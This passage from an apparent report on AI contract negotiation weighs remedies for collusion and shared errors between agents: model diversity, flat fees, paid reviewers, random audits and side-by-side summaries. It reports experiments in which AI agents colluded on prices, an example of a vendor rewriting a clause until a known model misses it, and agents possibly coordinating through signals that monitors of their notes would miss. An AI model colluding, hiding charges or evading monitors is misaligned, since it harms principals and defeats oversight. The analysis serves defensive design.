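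How surprising the agreement between models is depends on what it is compared with. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two independent students would also fail many of the same questions if some questions were harder than others. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and in some cases it reversed. They add that this method can hide real similarity, because a question that all the models get wrong for a shared reason will look like a hard question.

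The reason both agents missed a charge doesn't change what the principal pays, but it matters when choosing a remedy. A model from another company might catch a clause that only a particular family of models misreads, but it won't help much with a clause that is hard for every model.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose models that share fewer errors. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and used file compression to measure how many patterns each pair shared, beyond what character frequencies alone would explain. They compared this with the models' wrong answers on ten separate sets of questions. After correction for chance, the most dissimilar pairs had about half as much shared error as the most similar ones (0.086 against 0.167), though still more than chance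 would predict.

None of these tests involved leaving a charge out of a contract summary. The vendor's AI may also do better than a reader of the contract if it fills in the cost summary from the vendor's billing records, because those records would show the renewal charge even if the AI misreads the clause.

### Remedies and how they can fail

#### Different model suppliers

Using agents from different suppliers is cheap and may reduce shared errors. The evidence that it prevents learned coordination is weak, since in Lee's experiment a group of two Gemini and two Claude agents colluded more than four Gemini agents or four Claude agents did. Using different suppliers also doesn't address the agents' shared interest in closing a deal.

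Two products with different names may also run on the same model. A vendor that knows which model the principal's agent uses can buy access to that model and rewrite the renewal clause until the model fails to flag it. The principal could make this harder by having a second model, whose identity the vendor doesn't know, also read the contract. Before relying on the second model, the principal should test both on contracts whose hidden charges are already known, to see how often they miss the same ones.

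#### Rewards that do not depend on closing

The most direct way to address a shared interest in closing is to pay the developer of the principal's agent the same amount whether or not a deal goes through. There seems to be no published experiment on whether this makes an agent's summaries more complete, but the pricing results of Keppo and colleagues show that changing an agent's stated objective changes how far it cooperates with the other side. Forbidding collusion is less dependable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban produced no reliable improvement, although Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion.

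A flat fee can leave a developer with little reason to bargain well. Courts face the same problem with class counsel, so they often award them a percentage of what the class recovers. That works when the recovery is money, but not when it is a benefit that is hard to value, such as Subway's oven inspections. Similarly, if an agent's fee were based on savings, the calculation would need to subtract the renewal charge, or the agent would have a reason to leave the charge out.

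The vendor can undo the effect of a flat fee by paying the developer a commission, so the principal's contract with the developer should forbid payments from the other side, and the cost summary should list any that occur. A developer may also train its agent on user ratings, and people who get a deal may give higher ratings than people who don't. Even if the principal's side changes its incentives, the vendor still wants the contract signed.

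#### A reviewer paid for verified omissions

Paying reviewers for confirmed findings, as suggested earlier for contract critics, could also help counter collusion. Frank's objection shows how much a motivated outsider can find in the terms alone, but no one appears to have tested paying reviewers this way with AI negotiators. Unlike an objector, the reviewer should have no power to delay the deal, because anyone who can delay it can demand money to stop.

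The vendor could bribe the reviewer. In the software example, disclosing the charges costs the vendor $40,000, so it could offer the reviewer many times their $800 fee to keep quiet. Raising the fee isn't enough to prevent this. The firm gains exactly the $40,000 that the vendor loses, so a fee that matched the largest possible bribe would use up the firm's whole gain.

Several reviewers would be harder to bribe. Suppose five of them work separately and the firm pays $8,000 to the first who reports the charge. Each would want at least $8,000 to stay silent, because a reviewer who refused the bribe while the others accepted could collect the full fee. The vendor would then have to pay at least $40,000 to silence them all, while the firm would pay only one fee and keep $32,000 of its gain. But each reviewer might search less thoroughly, knowing that another could report first. The firm should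 also keep the reviewers' identities secret and forbid outside payments to them, much as Rule 23 now does for objectors.

No payment scheme can stop an AI reviewer from making the same mistakes as the AIs it checks. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges tended to mark a weaker model's wrong answers as correct when they made the same mistake themselves. If the AI reviewer, the buyer's agent and the vendor's AI all misread the clause, the reviewer can honestly report that nothing is missing.

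#### Random audits

An auditor could sample completed deals and compare each contract and its two summaries with the later invoices. Unlike someone reading the summaries before signing, the auditor can see what the vendor charged, so an audit can expose a cost that both summaries left out, whatever the reason. The audit comes too late to stop the principal from signing, but the rules could require a refund.

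The nearest evidence comes from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who studied pairs of AI sellers that could divide a market between them. An external monitoring system looked for signs of coordination, applied penalties under published rules and kept a log that nobody could rewrite. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. But the system monitored market outcomes throughout rather than sampling them at random. Coordination on output also leaves public evidence, unlike an omission from a private summary.

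The penalty has to be large enough to make up for the hidden charges that go undetected. If an auditor examines 5% of contracts and finds 80% of the hidden charges in them, the vendor has a 4% chance of being caught. It gains $40,000 by keeping quiet, so the penalty must exceed $1 million to remove its incentive. A small vendor could not pay that much, so auditing a larger share of contracts would be more realistic.

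An auditor that the vendor chooses and pays may prefer not to find much, so the platform should appoint the auditor and draw the sample. Reading the agents' notes for signs of a plan is unreliable. In Lee's experiment, words such as "collude" appeared in 23% of the notes by Gemini agents but in only 0.1% of those by GPT agents, whose prices were often higher. Agents might also coordinate through signals that a person reading the log would not recognise. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must cover how a company deploys its agents as well as their prompts and underlying models. For cost summaries, that would include checking whether the vendor gave its AI the billing records it needed to list the renewal charge.

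## Ballot pamphlets and readers faced with opposing claims

A vendor can be penalized after an audit, but the principal has to decide before the deal is signed, often quickly and with two conflicting accounts. Suppose the vendor's AI warns a software firm of heavy charges, perhaps with too much emphasis because the vendor could lose money by leaving one out. The firm's own agent replies that the charges hardly matter, and the manager has ten minutes to decide whether to approve the deal. Voters in a referendum face much the same task, and several governments send them official booklets to help.

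### Australia's Yes and No cases

In October 2023 Australians voted on whether to add an Indigenous Voice to their constitution. The Voice would have made representations to parliament and the government on matters relating to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. Voting was compulsory, and 47% of the 17.6 million people on the roll had never voted in a referendum, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Referendum Report 2023* (2023).

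The Australian government had planned to stop posting printed arguments to voters, but AAP reports that laws passed in March 2023 kept the practice. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Your official referendum booklet* (2023) set out the Yes and No cases on the proposed Voice to Parliament side by side, with up to 2,000 words each. Members of parliament who had voted for the proposal wrote the Yes case, and those who had voted against it wrote the No case. The commission had no legal power to correct or fact-check either. Its head, Tom Rogers, described its role "as a post-box only" in Times News Group's *AEC publishes “yes” and “no” cases for Voice to Parliament* (2023).

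Readers who compared the two cases found opposing claims about how the Voice's members would be selected. The Yes case said local Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people would choose them. The No case said nobody knew whether they would be elected or chosen. The booklet also printed the proposed amendment, which left the Voice's composition to parliament. So the Yes side was describing its plan, and the No side was pointing out that the constitution wouldn't guarantee it. A vendor's AI and a critic could disagree in the same way about the renewal charge if the AI reports that staff usually waive it and the critic reports that the contract lets them collect it.

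Outside checkers could settle only some of these disputes. For SBS News' *We gave the Voice to Parliament pamphlets to fact checkers*, a team at RMIT University added context to five Yes claims and four No claims. SBS warned that parliament would work out most of the details after the vote, so even claims that seemed alarmist were hard to rule out. Three lawyers at the University of New South Wales were more decisive. A summary by the Gilbert + Tobin Centre, where they work, says they found the Yes claims accurate and the No claims largely misleading, with relevant information left out. But the No authors had quoted one of the three, Gabrielle Appleby, to show how far the Voice would reach, so a sceptical voter might have doubted her detachment.

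The No case also quoted Greg Craven, a constitutional law professor, who had called the proposal "fatally flawed". It correctly described him as a supporter of the Voice, but he was still furious. CathNews (2023) reports that he had contacted the opposition leader's office beforehand to object to the use of his words, and that he called the result "simply deceptive" because it ignored his repeated promise to campaign for Yes. Thomas Mayo, a member of the government's referendum working group, also told The Canberra Times that the No side had misused remarks he made years earlier.

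The software in the debate experiments, which marks quotations as genuine, would have marked Craven's words as genuine too, but the complaint was about their context. A cost summary should quote the contract, link to the whole clause, and leave out remarks by people or their agents. Otherwise, a vendor could quote the firm's own agent calling the price "excellent" and omit the agent's complaint about the renewal charge later in the same message.

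#### What the pamphlet did to votes

The Voice referendum failed, with 39.9% voting Yes, but the polls can't isolate the pamphlet's effect. In JWS Research's *True Issues Indigenous Voice to Parliament Poll* (2023), voters who recalled mainly opposing campaign material favoured No by 52% to 43%, while those who recalled mainly supportive material favoured No by 61% to 34%. People may remember the messages that annoyed them, or the Yes campaign may have aimed its advertising at doubters. In Accent Research's *Understanding voter behaviour at the Voice referendum*, 41% of No voters chose the claim that the Voice would be divisive as their most important reason. That claim appeared both in the pamphlet and throughout the rest of the No campaign.

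The No case included the advice "If you don't know, vote no" twice. This advice works for a side that wants to keep things as they are, because that side wins if it creates enough doubt. A critic that earns a fee when the principal refuses a deal has the same advantage. It only needs to show that nobody can be sure how large the renewal charge is, not that the charge is large. The vendor can answer by stating a maximum charge.

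Printing everything doesn't remove the doubt either. In 1999 Australians voted on two constitutional changes, and the pamphlet ran to 72 pages. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Public Information Campaign* (2011) explains that the law required the pamphlet to show the altered parts of the constitution, and that there were so many that the commission printed the whole document to avoid confusion. It produced 12.9 million copies, at a cost of over $16 million including delivery. The government also ran a neutral education programme and paid for national Yes and No advertising campaigns, so voters had even more material to get through.

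### Rebuttals in California

For California's voter guide, supporters and opponents of a ballot measure each write an argument of up to 500 words and a rebuttal of up to 250 words to the other side's argument. The total is at most 1,500 words per measure, compared with Australia's 4,000, although a Californian ballot can carry ten measures or more. The guide also includes an analysis by the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst. Before printing, the state puts the text on public display for 20 days, during which a voter can ask a court to strike out false or misleading statements.

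Many voters manage without reading the ballot pamphlets. *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) reports an exit poll of 339 voters in Los Angeles County in 1988, when Californians faced five competing measures on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like those who knew the details.

A principal can't use this shortcut on the vendor, because the vendor wants the contract signed whether or not it is good for the firm. A recommendation from someone who shares the firm's interests would be more informative, if the firm could be sure who sent it. Lupia told Canadian legislators, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that most people won't read the fine print of a referendum and instead look for cues from groups with values like theirs. He warned that anyone can post a leaflet that falsely claims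 to come from such a group. A message marked "from your independent reviewer" would be just as easy to fake unless the platform confirmed the sender.

### Neutral authors in Oregon and Switzerland

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of about two dozen randomly selected voters spends several days questioning both campaigns and outside experts. The panel then writes a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet, giving its main findings and the best arguments on each side.

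In 2010 one panel studied Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for some repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers, and 21 of the 24 members opposed it. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) describes an online experiment in which some voters were shown the panel's statement. Those who read it knew more about the measure and were less likely to support it. The measure still passed with about 57% of the vote, so a good summary can change its readers' minds without changing the result.

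A week of work by 24 people is far too much for one software contract, but it could make sense for a standard contract that a vendor offers to thousands of firms. A panel of customers could write one page about the standard contract, and each new customer would need a cost summary only for the terms that differed from it.

Neutral authors can also get the facts wrong. In February 2016 the Swiss voted on an initiative to end the tax disadvantage of being married. In its booklet, the government put the number of affected two-earner couples at about 80,000. The initiative lost by about 55,000 votes, with 50.8% against. In 2018 the government admitted that the correct figure was about 454,000. The Federal Supreme Court annulled the result in April 2019, the first time it had done so for a nationwide vote.

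The initiative's supporters would have wanted to publish the higher figure, but the estimate came from the government's tax statistics. A neutral reviewer of a contract also depends on someone else's data. If it expects $24,000 in export charges, it should state whose records it used, so that the vendor or the firm can spot an error before signing. A Swiss court could order another vote three years later, but a firm that had already moved its data to the new software would find it much harder to start again.

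### When opposing arguments cancel out

Many experiments on *framing* have shown that people answer a question differently depending on which consideration its wording brings to mind. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that these experiments usually showed each person only one side's frame, whereas in politics people hear both. They asked Americans about government spending on the poor, presented as a chance for people to get ahead, as a cause of higher taxes, or as both, and about a rally by an extremist group, with free speech and public safety as the opposing frames. People who heard only one frame moved towards the side it favoured, while those who heard both tended to take the position that matched their existing values.

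This is encouraging for decisions that depend on what the principal wants. Suppose a firm's own agent describes a three-year commitment as a guarantee of stable service, and a critic describes it as a trap. If the firm expects to be sold next year, it will care about the right to leave, and hearing both descriptions should help it notice this. But whether the contract contains a renewal charge doesn't depend on what the firm wants. If one account puts the charge at $56,000 and the other at zero, a firm that assumes a figure in between is wrong whichever account is true.

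Opposing frames also don't always balance. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, first asked one group of people how strong various arguments seemed, then showed different combinations to other participants. For a proposal to limit a city's growth, for instance, one strong argument in favor was that it would preserve open space, and one against was that it would raise housing costs. Two strong arguments roughly cancelled out. When a strong argument met a weak one, the strong one prevailed, even if the weak one was repeated.

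"Strong" here means that people found the argument persuasive, whether or not it was correct. An AI can draft fifty versions of a warning and send the one that tests best. That version could easily be more persuasive than a dull but accurate line about clause 22, and a right of reply won't help if the reply is equally dull. The fixed form proposed earlier limits the problem because it leaves no room for more persuasive wording.

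### Marking down what an opponent offers

People tend to think less of a proposal once they learn that an opponent made it, an effect psychologists call *reactive devaluation*. *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (Ross and Stillinger, 1991) describes an experiment in which researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for large cuts in Soviet and American nuclear weapons, changing only the plan's supposed author.

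| Supposed author of the plan | People who thought it even-handed or good for the US |
|---|---|
| US president Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed strategy analysts | 80% |
| Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Another study took place at Stanford University while students were demanding that the university sell its shares in companies operating in South Africa. Students compared two compromise plans and tended to think less of whichever one the university was supposedly about to adopt. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found the same pattern in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" Versus "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written peace plan less favourably when they believed it came from the Palestinians.

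Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Gorbachev would hardly have proposed a plan that was bad for the Soviet Union, so the pedestrians could infer something about the plan from his name. The experiments can't show how much of the suspicion came from this inference and how much from hostility. They also involved bitter political conflicts, and a firm buying software may feel much less hostile to its vendor.

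A cost summary differs from these proposals because the vendor is reporting something that makes its own deal look worse. A manager has more reason to believe a vendor that admits to an $80,000 charge than one that denies it. Still, a suspicious manager could go wrong in two ways. The manager's own agent might suggest that the vendor is exaggerating the charges to push a more expensive all-inclusive plan. If the manager believes this and signs the original deal, the firm loses $20,000. Or the vendor might have halved the charges and accurately reported a total of $340,000 for software worth $360,000 to the firm. A manager who adds a tenth, on the assumption that vendors always understate their costs, will expect to pay $374,000 and refuse a deal that would have gained the firm $20,000.

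The best protection is to make it matter less to readers who wrote the summary. Once a program has matched each amount to its contract clause, the platform can present the list as checked contract terms, with the vendor's name underneath. The name should stay visible because some entries, such as an estimate of how often staff waive a charge, rest only on the vendor's word.

### Two speakers who can exaggerate

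Most of the economic models described earlier allow an informant to stay silent but not to lie. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, studied two speakers who know the truth, want opposite decisions, and can lie. Lying carries a penalty, such as the effort of constructing a false account or damage to the speaker's reputation, that grows with the size of the lie. The listener hears both reports and then chooses between two options.

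A speaker's payoff is

*gain if the preferred option wins* − *k* × *C*(*r*, *θ*)

where *θ* is the truth, *r* is the report, *C* measures the cost of the distance between them, and *k* sets how expensive lying is in general. A truthful report costs nothing. No speaker tells a lie so large that its cost exceeds the gain from winning, and this puts a limit on how far each can go.

In the software deal, signing would lose the firm $20,000, but the firm's own agent favors signing and a paid critic favors refusing. Vaccari shows that when the two speakers are evenly matched, the listener does best to follow whichever report is more extreme. If the critic honestly reports a loss of $20,000 and the agent claims a gain of $30,000, the firm signs. A critic that expects this has a reason to report a loss of $40,000 instead. The firm can't correct for this by subtracting a standard amount from every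 claim, because each speaker sometimes exaggerates and sometimes tells the truth. It learns something from the reports but still makes some wrong decisions.

The model also has solutions in which the listener always learns what they need to know, but Vaccari finds them fragile because they require the listener to interpret an unexpected report as a speaker deliberately harming their own case. Emons and Fluet, by contrast, find that the listener can undo both exaggerations and recover the truth. Their listener chooses from a continuous range, as a judge does when setting damages, whereas Vaccari's chooses between two options, as a principal does when deciding whether to ratify a deal. A principal who could also reply "yes, at $20,000 less" would be a little closer to the judge's position.

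Another result is that a higher penalty for one speaker's lies leads both speakers to reveal more, so penalizing the critic for false figures could also improve the agent's report. But a penalty that rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie won't necessarily keep lies small. In the evenly matched case, speakers facing such penalties are more likely to tell large lies than small ones.

#### The laboratory test

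Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, tried a version of this game with 192 students from the University of Trento. In each round, a computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero. Two senders saw the number, and a decision maker who had not seen it had to guess whether it was positive ("black") or negative ("red").

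One sender earned 1,200 points if the decision maker chose black and 400 for red. The other sender's payoffs were the reverse. A sender could report any number in the range but lost about 8.3 points for each unit the report was from the truth, so a lie of more than 96 units could never be profitable. The decision maker earned 600 points for a correct guess and 200 for a wrong one. In some sessions both senders reported, and in others only the first did. Groups changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

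| | One sender reports | Both senders report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that were exactly true | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Correct guesses | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Average points spent on lying, per group | 86 | 182 |

Adding an opponent more than doubled the amount spent on lying and did not significantly improve the decision makers' earnings. Decision makers were right 95% of the time when both senders reported the same colour, but only 49% of the time, no better than chance, when the reports conflicted. These figures imply that the senders disagreed in a little under half of the rounds.

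Agreement between two opposed speakers is therefore strong evidence. It is much weaker if both want the deal signed, as a vendor and the principal's own agent may. When the speakers disagreed, the students had only two numbers to go on. They couldn't ask questions or inspect evidence, as the human judges in the AI debates could, and there was no clause to look up.

Albertazzi and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed. A second expert helped in some experiments and made no difference in others. They also cite work by Agranov and colleagues, who found that competition between sellers made sellers lie more often and buyers more credulous. The check could do harm if having a second account makes the principal less careful.

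### Whether readers notice a blank

Putting two accounts side by side might help a reader see what one leaves out. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested something close to this with 173 people at the University of Nottingham. Each sender privately received a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. A receiver saw either the number or a blank, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

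In one version, a receiver dealt with a single sender. In the other, the receiver saw two senders' messages side by side and picked a favourite, who then had a 75% chance of being the one paid. Sheth expected receivers to be suspicious of a blank when they saw it beside a number.

Competition made the senders more open. They revealed a 2 in 41% of cases instead of 25%, and a 3 in 85% instead of 71%. The average hidden number fell from 1.85 to 1.62, but receivers' guesses for a blank were not detectably different from those with a single sender. Receivers earned more only because they saw fewer blanks.

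Other research also supports putting accounts side by side. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the neat one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the neat one and $27 for the torn one. Most people can't judge whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000.

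The two summaries of a software contract are more like Hsee's dictionaries than Sheth's senders. Sheth's senders held separate numbers, so readers couldn't use one sender's 4 to work out what the other had left blank. The vendor and the user's own agent describe the same contract, so "renewal, $56,000" in one summary shows readers exactly what is missing from the other. This only works if both summaries use the same list of entries in the same order. If both leave a charge blank, Sheth's result suggests that readers won't be suspicious enough. A program should withhold the approval button until somebody fills in the blanks.

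### Two summaries of the software contract

Suppose the $80,000 in extra charges consists of $24,000 for exporting data and $56,000 for renewal. An AI that wanted to alarm the firm, or to protect itself from any later complaint, might write:

> This contract will trap your firm. Punishing fees for access to your own data and spiralling renewal costs could push the bill past $500,000. Once you sign, there is no way out. Firms like yours often regret deals like this.

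A summary tied to clauses and sums would look like this:

| Cost | Clause | When you pay | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 3 | On signing | $300,000 |
| Data exports | 14 | $1,000 per export, with 24 expected | $24,000 |
| Renewal | 22 | $28,000 at the start of years two and three | $56,000 |
| Total | | | $380,000 |

> You cannot end the contract early (clause 19). Each export beyond 24 adds $1,000.

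The first summary is hard to refute. The bill could pass $500,000 if the firm exported its data more than 144 times, and nobody can prove that it won't. The Australian fact checkers had the same difficulty with claims about what the Voice might do. The manager's own agent would probably answer that such a bill is absurd and that the price is $300,000. The manager would then be in the same position as the Trento students who saw two opposing reports.

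The second summary leaves much less to argue about. The manager can confirm the renewal charge by reading clause 22. The firm's own agent can still claim that 24 exports is too many, but the firm's records will show how often it exports data now. With no exports, the total is $356,000 and the firm gains $4,000. It breaks even at four exports and loses money beyond that.

Earlier evidence also supports the second form. It gives the reader something specific to check, as the useful critics did in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, and it avoids the alarming language that Bubb warns against in the smoking example.

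Chong and Druckman's results count against the second summary, since people may find the first one stronger. A busy manager is also more likely to remember the word "trap" than clause 19. None of these experiments compared the two forms on people approving a real contract, so the second summary's advantage is a reasonable inference that still needs testing. The test should include some contracts worth signing, because an alarming summary would do well on a set of bad deals by persuading people to refuse them all.
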